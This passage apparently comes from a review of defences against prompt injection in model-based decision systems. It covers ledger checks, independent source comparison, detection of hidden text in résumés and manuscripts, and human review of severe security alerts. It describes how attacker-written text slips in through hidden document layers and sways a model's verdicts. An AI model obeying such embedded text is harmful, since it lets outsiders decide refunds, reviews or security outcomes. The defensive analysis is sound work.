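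An operator can sometimes protect part of a decision from untrusted text by splitting it into narrower questions. For example, a model or ordinary software can check a bank's own ledger to see whether it has paid a refund, without reading the customer's letter. Only the letter says what the customer is unhappy about, so a model must read it to answer that question, and an attacker's text can still affect the answer.

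### Checks that don't depend on the wording

When a question can't be answered without the attacker's text, the most direct remedy is to check the text's claims elsewhere. A trading program can look for the same news from a second publisher, and a security team can have software try a leaked key on the supplier's service. If the key works, it is real, whatever is written in the comment below it, but a failure is less conclusive because the key may have expired or may give access to something else.

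Pandey and Bhujang suggest a related rule for security logs, under which the model must name the fields that support a verdict of "harmless" and can't recommend inaction unless software can check the evidence. They didn't test this rule, and Watson and colleagues didn't test their advice to compare several sources either. Comparing sources helps only if they are independent, because two websites that copy the same false report don't confirm each other.

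Researchers have tested comparing the visible page with the extracted text, but this check finds only hidden text. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) explains that it can work because simple software that reads the image of a page often misses hidden layers that a document parser extracts. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, proposes comparing two independent versions of a manuscript's text and then testing how the reviewing model behaves. The large study of résumés used a comparison with the visible page as its second detector.

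Wang and colleagues recommend more precise criteria but didn't test them. Such criteria may help only a little, because LEVER doesn't always rely on reinterpreting the criterion. They also do nothing against a false statement that meets the criterion exactly.

The remaining defence is to have a person make the decision. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model's verdict on a severe security alert should only advise an analyst. The tests of confidence thresholds measured how many manipulated cases reach a reviewer, but not how well the reviewer decides them.

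Reviewers are expensive, so an operator has to choose which verdicts to send them. The consequences of a wrong verdict are a better guide than the model's confidence. For example, if a security alert concerns a key, the operator can require a test of the key or an engineer's approval before an outsider's text can close the alert. An attacker can still change the model's verdict, but the alert stays open for someone to handle.
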